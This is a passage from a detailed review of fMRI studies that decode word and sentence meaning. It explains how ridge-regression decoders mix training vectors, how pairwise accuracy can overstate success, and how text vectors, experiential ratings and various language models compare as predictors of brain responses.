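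The result was much worse when the candidates were the 60 nouns from the experiment. The left-out noun came first in 12 of 540 attempts, against 9 expected by chance. A word that comes first in a list also comes first in any part of the list that includes it. Since the decoder succeeded more often with 941 candidates than with these 60, the list of 941 can't have contained all the training words. When the training words were candidates, one of them usually ranked above the correct answer. Palatucci and colleagues acknowledge that their model was "undoubtedly biased" towards the words it was trained on.

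### Decoded vectors are mixtures of training vectors

This bias follows from the mathematics of ridge regression. Let X be the table of brain responses to n training words, after subtracting each voxel's average, and let y₁ to yₙ be the words' vectors, after subtracting the average vector. For a new brain response x, measured from the same voxel averages, the decoded vector is

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

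plus the average vector. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, derive this from the standard ridge solution. The list m has one weight per training word. These weights depend on the brain responses and on λ but not on the word vectors, so they are the same for every embedding dimension. The decoder can therefore only mix the vectors it was trained on.

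In the earlier example, one voxel responds to three training words with −1, 0 and 1, and λ = 2. Suppose the words are "hammer", "table" and "dog". If the voxel responds to a new word with 0.8, the three weights are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the decoded vector is the average vector plus 0.2 times the "dog" vector minus 0.2 times the "hammer" vector. The decoded vector for any new word lies on one line, parallel to the line from "hammer" to "dog". With more voxels, decoded vectors can vary in more directions, but each is still the average vector plus a weighted sum of the training words' vectors.

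The centred vectors of 170 training words add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the other 169, and their linear combinations span at most 169 dimensions. GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, so the decoder's predictions cannot vary along at least 131 of them. All the training words have the same value along any direction in these remaining dimensions, and the decoder returns that value for every brain image, even if the scans are perfect.

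If word vectors pointed in random directions, the decoder could reproduce about 56% of a new vector's squared length (169/300) on average. Even without noise, its prediction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.75 with the correct vector. Real word vectors vary more along some directions than others, and Pereira and colleagues chose their words to cover the space, so the true loss is probably smaller.

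How much of the animacy direction the decoder can recover depends on how one defines that direction. If it is the average vector of the training animals minus the average vector of the training tools, it is a linear combination of training vectors, and the decoder can recover all of it. A direction computed from thousands of other nouns may lie partly outside the span of the training vectors, and the decoder can recover only the part within that span.

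The limit matters less when there are more training words, and more when the vectors are longer. The Chinese data set has 672 words, enough to span all 300 dimensions. But a vector in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, and 170 words would cover about 4% of those dimensions. Encoding has the same problem. When ridge regression predicts a voxel from model vectors, its weights are also a mixture of the training vectors, so the prediction doesn't depend on any direction along which the training words don't vary.

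The exact limit applies only when all dimensions share one λ and the same voxels, as they did for Palatucci and colleagues. Pereira and colleagues used the same voxels for every dimension but set λ separately for each. The weights m then differ between dimensions, and the decoded vector can leave the space that the training vectors span. This adds little information, because if the training words don't vary along a direction, their scans can't be used to learn how brain responses relate to it. Any movement along that direction comes from shrinking some dimensions more than others. There is no reason to expect that movement to be correct unless GloVe's individual dimensions, which would change if the embedding space were rotated, correspond to something in the brain.

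Noise further reduces the number of usable directions. In effect, ridge regression splits the training responses here into at most 169 independent patterns across voxels and keeps a share s²/(s² + λ) of each one, where s² is the pattern's total squared strength over the training words. In the one-voxel example, s² and λ are both 2, so the decoder keeps half. If 20 of the 169 patterns are strong, with s² = 9λ, and the other 149 are weak, with s² = λ/9, the decoder keeps 90% of each strong pattern and 10% of each weak one. These shares add up to about 33, so the decoder is roughly as flexible as one with 33 free directions. Noisier scans usually need a larger λ, which lowers this number.

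### When the training examples form clusters

The harm from this depends on how varied the training examples are. Shirakawa and colleagues call it "output dimension collapse" when a decoder's predictions stay within a small part of the space because its training examples do. They studied decoders that try to reconstruct what a person is looking at. These decoders use brain responses to predict vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and an image generator then turns the vectors into a picture.

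Two well-known methods of this kind had produced impressive pictures with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a very large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP vectors of the photographs' captions and found only about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many closely matched a training photograph even in layout.

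To see how much the methods relied on this overlap, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster at a time from the training data. They then decoded the test images from that cluster and checked which of the 40 cluster averages was closest to each decoded vector. As a control, they trained on the same number of images without removing the cluster. Removing a cluster substantially lowered its accuracy in every case, often to 0%, where chance was 2.5%. The decoded vectors tended to fall within other clusters.

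Pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance in the same test. A skiing photograph that the decoder places among the surfers is in the wrong cluster, but it is still closer to skiing than to a giraffe. Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for how high the score can go without any fine detail. If the test items fall into k equally large categories, and the decoder guesses within a category but separates items from different categories with accuracy q, pairwise accuracy is

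0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) × q

A decoder that distinguishes only broad categories, and guesses between words in the same category, can still score well above the 0.5 expected by chance in pairwise matching. With two equally sized categories and perfect separation, its expected accuracy is 0.75. With four, it can reach 0.77, the average that Pereira and colleagues reported for single words, by correctly matching 86% of pairs from different categories. Their decoder may well have done more than sort words into four broad groups, but that score alone doesn't prove it.

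Other results suggest that the overlap explained much of the apparent success. The two methods did far worse on a data set whose test categories were absent from training, producing realistic pictures of the wrong things even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. For one of the methods, Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled each voxel's responses across the test images, which destroyed the information about what the person saw. When they generated five pictures per image and kept the best, as the method's developers had done, some still looked convincing. They conclude that the pictures came mostly from classifying brain responses into trained categories, combined with content made up by the image generator.

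Their simulations are more encouraging. These used ridge decoders trained on noisy "brain responses" computed from clusters of artificial vectors. With few training clusters, the decoders always identified the clusters they had been trained on but never identified new ones. With more clusters and the same total amount of data, accuracy on new clusters rose to the same level as on trained ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. A training set therefore has to vary along all the important dimensions but doesn't have to cover every region of the space.

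The mixture equation applies to word vectors as well as image vectors, and pairwise accuracy has the same weakness for both. Word studies score the decoded vector directly, so there is no image generator to invent content. Lack of variety in the training set is also a smaller problem. Pereira and colleagues took each word from a different cluster, so their decoder trained on 170 topics for 300 dimensions, compared with about 40 topics in the photographs. The simulations support building a training set this way, but they used large amounts of data for every cluster, while the word decoder had only one averaged brain image for each.

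### Whether a sparse map avoids the limit

Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) show in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* that a small training set can cause the collapse even without clusters. They calculate the best prediction a ridge decoder could make, which is the mixture of training vectors closest to the correct vector. Better scans cannot remove the error that remains.

They applied this calculation to a decoder trained on 1,200 photographs. The unreachable part was 70% of the decoder's total error on photographs from new categories and 40% on artificial shapes. These figures don't transfer directly to words, because the image vectors had about a million numbers, or roughly 800 per training example, while the word decoder's vectors had fewer than two per example. But the calculation needs no brain data, so researchers could run it on a list of words before scanning anyone.

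Otsuka and colleagues also analyse a way around the limit, which is to select a different set of voxels for each dimension. The dimensions then no longer share the weights m, and the decoded vector can leave the space of training mixtures. This helps if each dimension depends on only a few voxels and the selection picks them out, but selecting voxels at random gives no benefit.

Selecting the right voxels could greatly reduce error when the data are clean. Suppose there is one training example for every five dimensions, each dimension depends on 8% of the voxels, and the noise has a standard deviation one-tenth that of the signal. With the signal's variance set to 1, their formula gives an average squared error of 0.81 for a decoder that uses all voxels and 0.017 for one that uses exactly the right voxels. If the noise's standard deviation is instead five times the signal's, which is about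 the level they estimate for the image data, the errors are 25.99 and 25.91. Even perfect voxel selection would hardly matter in that case, because nearly all of the error comes from noise that no decoder could predict.

The real data are consistent with this. Selecting voxels separately for each dimension reduced the error only modestly for vectors from an image-recognition network, and not at all for CLIP vectors. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads each piece of information over many dimensions, so no single dimension depends on just a few voxels. GloVe vectors probably have the same problem, since nothing ties their individual dimensions to particular properties. Separate voxel selection is therefore unlikely to help a word decoder reach many new directions.

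### Leaving out a word or its whole category

If researchers leave "celery" out of training but include "corn" and "carrot", a decoder can succeed by recognising vegetables, but if they leave out all vegetables, it has to identify celery from properties that it learned from other things.

When Mitchell and colleagues left out whole categories, the score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.70, which is evidence that something carries over between categories. But this is a pairwise score, and the later work on photographs shows that such a score can stay above chance even when the predictions fall in the wrong category. For example, size alone may be enough to distinguish celery from an airplane.

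A more recent test uses a language model to describe the brain responses. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) built CorText, which converts the responses from each of 100 brain regions into a vector that Llama 3.1 8B can process alongside a written question. Small nonlinear networks do the conversion, so the mixture equation doesn't apply. Bosch and colleagues trained CorText on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Aware of the overlap problem, they also trained three more versions on one participant's data. One version's training data excluded images of zebras, another's excluded surfers and the third's excluded airplanes.

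They then used each version to caption scans from its missing category. None of the 20 published captions from the version trained without zebras included the word "zebra", but all of them mentioned a four-legged animal, and nine mentioned giraffes. Half of the captions for surfing images described skiing or snowboarding, and those for airplanes often mentioned trains, boats or motorcycles. Bosch and colleagues see this as correct classification at a more abstract level, such as "four-legged animal". But a system that always picks the most similar category it was trained on would produce the same captions.

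Descriptions that combine familiar properties in a new way would help distinguish these explanations. One caption for a zebra image reads "Two black and white horses grazing in a field", which nearly describes zebras. But "black and white" also appears in captions for surfing images, so the match could be a coincidence.

Bosch and colleagues also asked each version to choose between "zebra", "surfer" and "airplane". They report that the versions trained without zebras and without surfers were right every time they gave a usable answer, although the published list for surfers includes one "zebra" and one "airplane". The version trained without airplanes was right 58.3% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. A version that had learned to recognize two of the options could find the third by elimination. To rule this out, they trained another version without any of the three categories and report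 that it also did well.

This is the best evidence here that decoding can reach a category with no training scans. The test requires only fairly coarse distinctions, because zebras, surfers and airplanes have little in common. If the brain responses indicate an animal in a field, what Llama learned from text is enough to choose "zebra". Palatucci and colleagues used a list of properties for the same purpose in 2009. Choosing between "zebra" and "horse" would be a much harder test. The decoding also made some use of the withheld words, because the last step of the conversion used a fixed set of directions computed from all of the participant's training captions, including those about the missing category.

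The 180-concept experiment is stricter than leaving out a single word but less strict than leaving out a whole category. Each of its words comes from a different cluster, so leaving out "bird" removes the only training target from the bird cluster. In that sense it is stricter than leaving out "celery" and keeping "corn". But the researchers left out only ten words at a time, and broad categories contain many clusters. Food, for example, has 12 words in the list. If the ten words are chosen at random, on average more than ten of the other 11 food words stay in training when one is tested. The experiment therefore tests whether a decoder can handle a new topic after training on related ones, but not whether it can do so when a whole domain is missing.

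Without a test on left-out categories, it is hard to tell whether a decoder has learned a direction such as animacy. A decoder trained on horses, dogs, hammers and saws could give a left-out cow a high animacy score just because cows resemble horses. Researchers could instead train it without any insects or vehicles, then compare the animacy scores of decoded insects and vehicles. If it had learned only the brain responses to mammals and hand tools, we would not expect it to score a beetle above a truck. Animacy would become the likeliest explanation only if the decoder scored many such pairs of categories correctly, including pairs where the living thing is the smaller or less familiar one.

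## Whether decoded vectors keep the right similarity structure: Minnema and Herbelot, 2019

A decoder can identify words well above chance and still put them in the wrong places relative to one another. Minnema and Herbelot tested for this by evaluating the 180-concept decoder on several new measures, and it did badly on all of them. Their result is relevant to the claim that brains and text models share a similarity structure, with "dog" close to "cat" and far from "hammer" in both.

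### Perfect identification in a distorted space

An example with four words in a plane shows how this can happen.

| Word | Text vector | Decoded vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| cat | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| hammer | (3, 0) | (2, −1) |
| saw | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |

Real studies compare vectors by correlation or cosine, but ordinary distance is easier to picture. The decoded vector for "dog" is 1.4 units from the text vector for "dog" and 2.2 from the next nearest text vector, "hammer". The same pattern holds for the other three words, so pairwise accuracy and rank accuracy are both perfect.

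However, the distances between the decoded vectors are badly wrong. "Dog" is 2 units from "cat" and 3 from "hammer" in the text space, but 4 from "cat" and 1 from "hammer" in the decoded space. Every word has the wrong nearest neighbour, and the correlation between the six text distances and the six decoded distances is about −0.1.

This decoder has squeezed the space horizontally and stretched it vertically. The horizontal axis still separates the animals from the tools, although the gap has shrunk from 3 to 1. A distorted space can therefore preserve a direction such as animacy, and a space with good overall structure can lose one. Ridge regression also changes the proportions of a space, because it shrinks poorly measured directions more than well measured ones.

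The pairwise rule is lenient in another way. Pereira and colleagues did not publish their scoring code, but Minnema and Herbelot read their description to mean that only the highest of the four similarities matters, so one good vector is enough. Suppose the decoded vector for "dog" has a similarity of 0.6 with "dog" and 0.1 with "cat", while the one for "cat" has a similarity of −0.2 with "cat" and 0.5 with "dog". The highest value is 0.6, so the pair counts as correct even though the decoded vector for "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "cat". If only one of the 180 words were badly decoded, pairwise accuracy could still be 100%.

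Rank accuracy scores each decoded vector separately, so a good vector can't make up for a bad one as it can in a pairwise test. Comparing the two scores therefore shows how much this effect matters. Suppose a decoder produced excellent vectors for 30% of the words and noise for the rest. About 51% of pairs would contain at least one excellent vector and be matched correctly, and guessing would get half of the others right, for a pairwise accuracy of about 0.76. Rank accuracy would be only 0.65. The real decoder's rank accuracy is much closer to its pairwise accuracy, so its success is probably spread over more than 30% of the words.

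### Six scores for the same decoder

Minnema and Herbelot rebuilt the decoder from the original scans and closely reproduced the published pairwise and rank accuracies. They then added four more measures. A perfect decoder would score 1 on all six measures.

| Measure | Random vectors | Average participant | Best participant | Predictions averaged over participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
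| Rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Cosine with the correct vector | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| R² | −3.19 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of similarity tables | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The cosine measures how closely a decoded vector points towards its target. A value of 0.09 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. This can still be enough to identify a word, because two random directions in a 300-dimensional space typically have a cosine only about 0.06 away from zero, so the decoded vector is often more similar to the right word than to the wrong ones.

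R² compares the decoder's squared errors with those from always predicting the average value of each dimension. A score of −0.46 means that the errors were 46% larger than if the decoder had ignored the brain altogether. This sounds devastating, but much of it is a matter of length. If c is the cosine between the decoded and correct vectors, and s is the length of the decoded vector divided by that of the correct one, both measured from the average vector, then R² is roughly

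2cs − s²

With c = 0.09, a decoded vector about three-quarters as long as its target gives an R² of −0.46. Shortening it to 9% of the target's length would raise R² to about 0.01. The other five measures would stay the same because they depend only on direction. R² is therefore negative mainly because the decoded vectors are too long for how little they resemble their targets.

The last two measures concern similarity structure. To measure nearest-neighbour overlap, Minnema and Herbelot listed each word's ten nearest neighbours in the decoded space and in the text space, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number of distinct words across the two lists. A score of 0.05 means that the lists shared about one of their ten words, compared with about half a word expected by chance. Averaging the predictions raised the overlap to two shared words.

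For the final measure, Minnema and Herbelot calculated the similarity between every pair of decoded vectors and between every pair of text vectors, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.08 for the average participant, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance, and 0.25 for averaged predictions, or about 6%. Both are lower than the correlations Pereira and colleagues found for sentences, although differences in topic may have raised those.

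### How much of the distortion is noise

Ridge regression fits each GloVe dimension separately. This seemed unsuitable to Minnema and Herbelot because a single dimension means little by itself, so they trained a linear network on all 300 dimensions together. They also trained a convolutional network that took the whole three-dimensional brain image as input. Both networks did worse than ridge regression on all six measures.

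Extra training data helped a little. Using four brain images per word, one for each kind of presentation plus their average, raised the average participant's similarity-table correlation from 0.08 to 0.11. Training each brain image on the vectors of six neighbouring words as well as its own raised it only to 0.09. Adding scans from the sentence experiment gave 0.13, but that average covers only the participants who returned for that experiment, and their scans were probably easier than average to decode. With averaged predictions, the correlation was 0.25 or 0.26 for each kind of extra data.

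Averaging the predictions over participants was by far the most effective remedy, which suggests that noise in individual scans causes much of the distortion. If each of the 16 participants' decoded vectors had a cosine of 0.09 with the correct one and their errors were unrelated, averaging would reduce the squared error to a sixteenth and raise the cosine to roughly 0.34. The actual cosine rose to only 0.22. If the shortfall comes from errors that all participants share, even an unlimited number of similar participants would raise the cosine to only about 0.27.

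Such shared errors could come from the method, since every participant's decoder learned from the same few words and all the decoded vectors therefore lack the same directions. The errors could also come from the text vectors, if people agree about a concept in ways that GloVe doesn't capture. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of words also makes the structure hard to recover. Few of the 180 words have close neighbours in the list, because each came from a different cluster. According to Minnema and Herbelot, the correct neighbours of "dog" are "pig", "toy" and "bear". A decoder that returned "fish", "play" and "bird" would score nothing for them, though they hardly seem worse. Minnema and Herbelot suggest using words that each have some very close neighbours and some distant ones.

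The low scores therefore do not establish how alike the two spaces are, but they show that a pairwise accuracy of 0.76, or even 0.93, is poor evidence that brains and text models organise concepts in the same way.

### Comparing brains and models without a fitted map

Researchers can also correlate the brain's table of distances between concepts directly with a model's, without a decoder. Because this method, called representational similarity analysis, fits no weights, it avoids the bias of a fitted map but cannot discount voxels or dimensions unrelated to meaning. It usually gives lower correlations.

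When Bavaresco and colleagues applied this method to the 180 concepts, they averaged the participants' distance tables because the individual tables were so noisy. Even so, the highest correlation for words in sentences was 0.10, in the language network, with VisualBERT, a 2019 model trained on text and images. GloVe did not differ significantly from several much larger models, including Mistral, so the weak match is not simply due to the age of Minnema and Herbelot's vectors.

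With pictures, VisualBERT's correlation reached 0.48 in the visual network, but the vision-language models had received the same pictures as the participants. When Bavaresco and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the word as input, the correlations fell sharply for VisualBERT and three other models but hardly changed for LXMERT and IDEFICS2. Much of the apparent agreement for those first four models came from the pictures rather than from what the models had learned about the concepts.

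Ryskina and colleagues instead used the three regions where they had found consistent responses to a concept across formats. They averaged each concept's responses over the formats and compared the distances between concepts with those in 15 models. Every model matched every region better than a baseline with shuffled concepts. They reported the best layer for each model but also used the best layer for the baseline, so picking layers does not explain the result. Larger models did not match clearly better than smaller ones.

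The visual region among the three shows little preference for language. Within it, models predicted responses better in voxels that responded more consistently to concepts (mean correlation 0.33), but not in voxels that responded more to sentences than to made-up words (0.01). The agreement there is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of language processing, though it could depend largely on a few broad divisions, such as concrete versus abstract words.

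Comparing languages helps separate the content of words from their form. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They took hidden states from three versions of BERT, each trained on only one of these languages, and averaged the states over each sentence.

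To compare the models, they split the roughly 1,650 sentences in half. They used one half to find the rotation that best aligned two models' vectors, then tested it on the other. A rotation preserves all distances, so unlike regression it could not correct the stretched space in the four-word example. The correlation between the aligned vectors averaged 0.115 above that for untrained models, and peaked at 0.154 in the later middle layers. The models share some structure across languages, but not much by this measure.

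The brain results were stronger. Zada and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each person's responses, using the BERT model for that person's language. They then compared its predictions for a held-out part of the story with the average responses of people who had heard the same sentences in another language. The encoding models predicted responses in nearly the same places across languages as within a language (the two accuracy maps correlated at 0.974), but slightly less accurately, especially in areas that process speech sounds.

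This is good evidence that much of what the models predict depends on the story's content and not on the sound or spelling of its words. It is weaker evidence for shared similarity structure, because the link to the brain was an ordinary regression, which can stretch and squeeze the embedding space. Any feature that survives translation could improve the predictions, including how emotional a sentence is. Zada and colleagues also point out that they used a single children's book, professionally translated to preserve its meaning, which may have reduced the differences between languages.

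*Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* reports using the brain patterns of English or Mandarin speakers to identify 28 abstract concepts in speakers of the other language. Some of the dimensions underlying those patterns were more prominent in one language than in the other, so people's brain responses can agree well enough to identify a concept and still differ along particular dimensions.

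### Ratings of experience as a rival to text vectors

A match between a text model and the brain is less informative if a very different description of the same words matches equally well. One such description comes from asking people how strongly they associate a word with various kinds of experience. They might rate, from 0 to 6, how much a banana has a characteristic colour. Averaged across people, the ratings for many sensory, motor, emotional and social attributes form a vector in which each number has a known meaning.

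Anderson, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *An Integrated Neural Decoder of Linguistic and Experiential Meaning*, compared vectors of 65 such ratings with GloVe. Fourteen people read 240 short sentences 6 or 12 times each. The researchers represented each sentence as the sum of its content words' vectors. They left out two sentences at a time, along with any other sentence that shared a content word with either.

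They decoded without regression. For each of two left-out sentences, they listed how similar its brain response was to the responses to about 218 other sentences, and made the same list from the model vectors. They then checked whether the brain lists matched the model lists better when paired correctly than when swapped. They scored each pairing by the sum of its two matches, so a good match on one sentence could not outweigh a larger error on the other.

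The ratings and GloVe did equally well, and combining them did better than either. But their tables of similarities between the 242 content words had a correlation of only about 0.2. Two quite different arrangements of the same words can therefore produce similar decoding accuracy.

The ratings and GloVe differed when Anderson and colleagues compared each model's similarity table for all 240 sentences with those from the brain. Of the variance that the two models explained together, about half could be explained by either model, about 40% only by the ratings, and 10% only by GloVe. The researchers could not say why the ratings had a clear advantage here but not in decoding. They had chosen the brain regions in earlier work with the ratings, which might have favoured the ratings, although combining the models also improved decoding in other sets of regions.

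Part of GloVe's match with the brain may therefore come from everyday properties that both kinds of vector reflect. For instance, an animacy direction in GloVe might predict brain responses because animals move, a property the ratings also record.

Anderson and colleagues also found evidence that noise is not the only limit. Combining the decoding decisions of all 14 people raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.97, much like the improvement Minnema and Herbelot saw. But other people's brain responses identified a person's sentences better than the two models combined, especially when a sentence contained an abstract word. People's responses must therefore share structure that both models lack. Some of that structure may concern spelling or grammar rather than meaning.

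Studies of single words also favour the ratings, at least over older text vectors. *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (Bavaresco and Fernández, 2025) describes two fMRI studies by Fernandino and colleagues (2022), in which 48 experiential ratings matched the brain's similarity structure better than word2vec, GloVe or a hierarchy of categories. Bavaresco and Fernández reanalysed one of these studies, with 36 people and 320 nouns, and added newer models. The ratings correlated at 0.27 with the brain's distance table, and BERT at 0.23. The comparison slightly favoured BERT because the researchers used its three best-matching layers.

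Removing the structure that BERT shared with the ratings left more than 40% of BERT's original correlation, so BERT also captures something that the ratings don't. BERT did better than the ratings on nouns for events but worse on nouns for objects. The task may have helped the ratings, because participants had to judge how often they encountered each thing in daily life.

Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, found the same advantage over word2vec and GloVe in eight healthy people and six people with language impairments from a stroke. The sample is small, and the participants looked at pictures while silently listing each thing's features, which again seems likely to bring experience to mind.

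Whether text vectors or models with experiential information better match the brain's similarity structure may depend on the brain area. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* (Carota, Nili and colleagues, 2024) found that text vectors matched this structure in left inferior frontal and anterior temporal areas. Models that included experiential information matched it in an area involved in movement and in areas further back in the temporal lobe. For words about objects, only the models with experiential information matched it in two areas at the back of the left hemisphere.

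Behavioural studies of priming, in which reading one word speeds up the response to a related word, give similar results. In *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, similarity between text vectors predicted priming only to the extent that it also predicted similarity between experiential ratings. The study notes that other text models might predict priming beyond what the ratings explain. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that vectors from large language models best accounted for people's similarity judgements, so the advantage of ratings over older text vectors may not extend to newer models.

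Text also captures some kinds of experience better than others. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used ridge regression to predict people's ratings of words from text vectors. Across 2,859 words, the predictions reproduced part of the similarity structure of people's ratings, but they were closer to those ratings for vision than for taste and smell. Directions in a text model may therefore differ in how well they match human experience.

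## Different models, similar scores: Gauthier and Ivanova, 2018

Researchers can decode sentences about equally well using ratings of experience or GloVe vectors, although the two arrange words quite differently. Gauthier and Ivanova had already found something similar among language models. They decoded the vectors of seven models, built for different purposes, from the same brain scans. Decoding worked about equally well for four of the seven, so it is hard to say what a good score shows about any one model.

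### Seven models and one set of scans

The scans came from the eight people who read 384 sentences in Pereira and colleagues' second experiment. Each model turns a sentence into a vector and uses that vector for its own task. For each person and model, Gauthier and Ivanova fitted a ridge regression from brain responses to sentence vectors. They then ranked all 384 sentences by similarity to each decoded vector and recorded the correct sentence's position, counting from 0. A perfect decoder would average 0, and guessing would average about 192.

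| Model | What its training rewards | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Matching how often words occur together | Among the best four |
| Skip-thought | Reconstructing the neighbouring sentences | Among the best four |
| InferSent | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Among the best four |
| DisSent | Judging how two sentences are connected | Among the best four |
| ConvS2S | Translating English into French | Above chance |
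| Order embeddings | Matching captions to images | Above chance |
| Sentiment network | Telling positive from negative film reviews | Not above chance |

The best average rank was about 100, or a rank accuracy of 0.74. The best four models' scores did not differ significantly, but with eight participants the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Gauthier and Ivanova do not mention holding out any sentences when fitting their decoders. But with so many voxels, a decoder scored on its own training sentences would rank most of them near the top. The average ranks of 100 or worse suggest that they tested on held-out sentences.

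The sentences cover 24 topics, with 16 sentences on each. A decoder that always identified the right topic and then guessed among its sentences would have an average rank of about 8. An average rank of 100 therefore requires much less than perfect knowledge of the topic. Any model whose vectors separate topics such as accordions and butterflies has enough information to reach that rank, whatever else the model can do.

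### What a good score leaves open

Gauthier and Ivanova object to calling a brain response a "semantic representation" just because a decoder can predict word vectors from it. Word vectors reflect many things, including a word's frequency, grammatical role and broader category. The same score would therefore be consistent with the decoder reading out meaning, syntax or category membership.

Their other objection is that decoding doesn't show what the brain uses the information for. Drawing on philosophers of neuroscience, they argue that a claim about representation is incomplete until it specifies which mechanisms produce the representation and which ones use it, and decoding identifies neither. A good score therefore doesn't show that the brain performs a model's task. If it did, people reading a sentence would have to be translating it into French and matching it to a picture at the same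 time.

This argues convincingly against inferring the brain's task from a decoding score. It is compatible with the weaker claim that brains and models share information, since all seven models could share some of the same information with the brain.

Gauthier and Ivanova suggest choosing models that specify a mechanism. Their example is a 2008 vision study that predicted brain responses using filters like those earlier research had found in early visual areas. Its success supported both the conclusion that the brain represents these features and a particular account of how it computes them. They also recommend dividing a model's features into groups, such as visual, syntactic and semantic ones, and measuring how much of the brain response each group explains.

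### Whether the models share content

To find out why several models did well, Gauthier and Ivanova also predicted each model's sentence vectors from every other model's. The four best-decoded models predicted one another relatively well. Models that were easier to predict from GloVe were also mostly easier to decode from the brain. The similar scores may therefore come from content the models share, such as the topic of a sentence.

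The evidence has a weakness. A skip-thought vector has 4,800 numbers, and there were only 384 sentences. Gauthier and Ivanova mention neither a penalty nor held-out sentences for this comparison. Without either, a regression from such long vectors could fit any other model's vectors perfectly.

Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, made a larger and better-controlled comparison of 100 sets of language features, including word embeddings, the layers of several language and translation models, and labels such as parts of speech. For each set, they trained a linear network to compress GloVe vectors into the 20 numbers that best predicted its features, so every set was limited to the same number of dimensions. They then tested how well those 20 numbers predicted each of the other sets on a story not used in training.

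The results placed the 100 sets on a map, with similar sets close together. One axis ran from the embedding of the current word, through the middle layers of language models, to the embedding of the next word. A set's position on the map indicated how well the set could predict fMRI responses to spoken stories. How well a model fits the brain therefore depends partly on what it has in common with other models. But the map's first two dimensions explained only 22% and 10% of the variation, so the sets also differ in many other ways.

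Shared content could also explain why language models trained to predict the next word fit brain data well. Some researchers take this fit as evidence that the brain is also constantly predicting the next word. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) found that the representations in a language model that best predict future words predict brain responses less well than other representations in the same model. They argue that language models fit brain data because the models capture a wide variety of linguistic features.

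*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* provides similar evidence from vision. It measured how often the dimensions of each of 162 networks also appeared in the others. Networks with more of these common dimensions better predicted recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). The study suggests that networks and brains resemble each other because the same visual world shapes both.

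Even so, the models may also match different parts of the brain response. Suppose two models each explain 10% of a voxel's variance. A regression that uses both will explain about 10% if they carry the same information, and about 20% if their information is unrelated. Decoding one model at a time cannot distinguish these cases, but an encoding model that combines the two can.

If all four of the best models represent a concept such as animacy, their success may partly reflect animacy information in the brain. But their similar scores would give no reason to prefer one model's animacy direction over another's, even if robots or corals count as more animate along one direction than the other.

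### Training one model for different tasks

The seven models differed in design and vector length as well as in their tasks. Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, removed most of these differences by further training copies of one model, BERT, on different tasks. They used the same 384 sentences and tested every decoder on sentences it had not been trained on.

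In Gauthier and Levy's later study, the scores did separate the models. Further training on question answering, entailment or sentiment made BERT's vectors harder to decode, while training it to recognise paraphrases made no clear difference. The vectors became easier to decode only when Gauthier and Levy shuffled the words within each paragraph and trained BERT to fill in missing words in the shuffled text. These vectors were also easier to decode than GloVe's.

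A model trained on shuffled paragraphs can learn which words occur together in a passage, but little about how they form sentences. People use word order when they read, so the result can't mean that this model understands sentences as people do. Gauthier and Levy suggest that fMRI and linear decoding may not detect fine syntactic detail. If so, the ranking favours models that mainly represent what these methods can detect.

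In decoding, the target also changes with each model. A vector that mostly reflects topic is an easier target than one that also records who did what to whom, even if the brain represents both. Encoding avoids this problem because all the models predict the same brain responses.

### Recovering the model that generated the data

Even with a common target, the best-scoring model may be the wrong one. Researchers can test for this by generating artificial data from one model, fitting all the candidates to those data and checking whether the model that generated them scores best. If it often doesn't, the same comparison on real data is unreliable.

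Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for 20 vision models and human judgements about photographs. People saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of each model's features to 4.5 million of these judgements. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgements, with enough randomness to match the disagreement between people. Finally, they fitted all 20 models to the artificial data from scratch and tested them on new images.

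The model that had generated the data won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgements (chance is 5%), less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, as one version of CLIP often won on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of features did not help.

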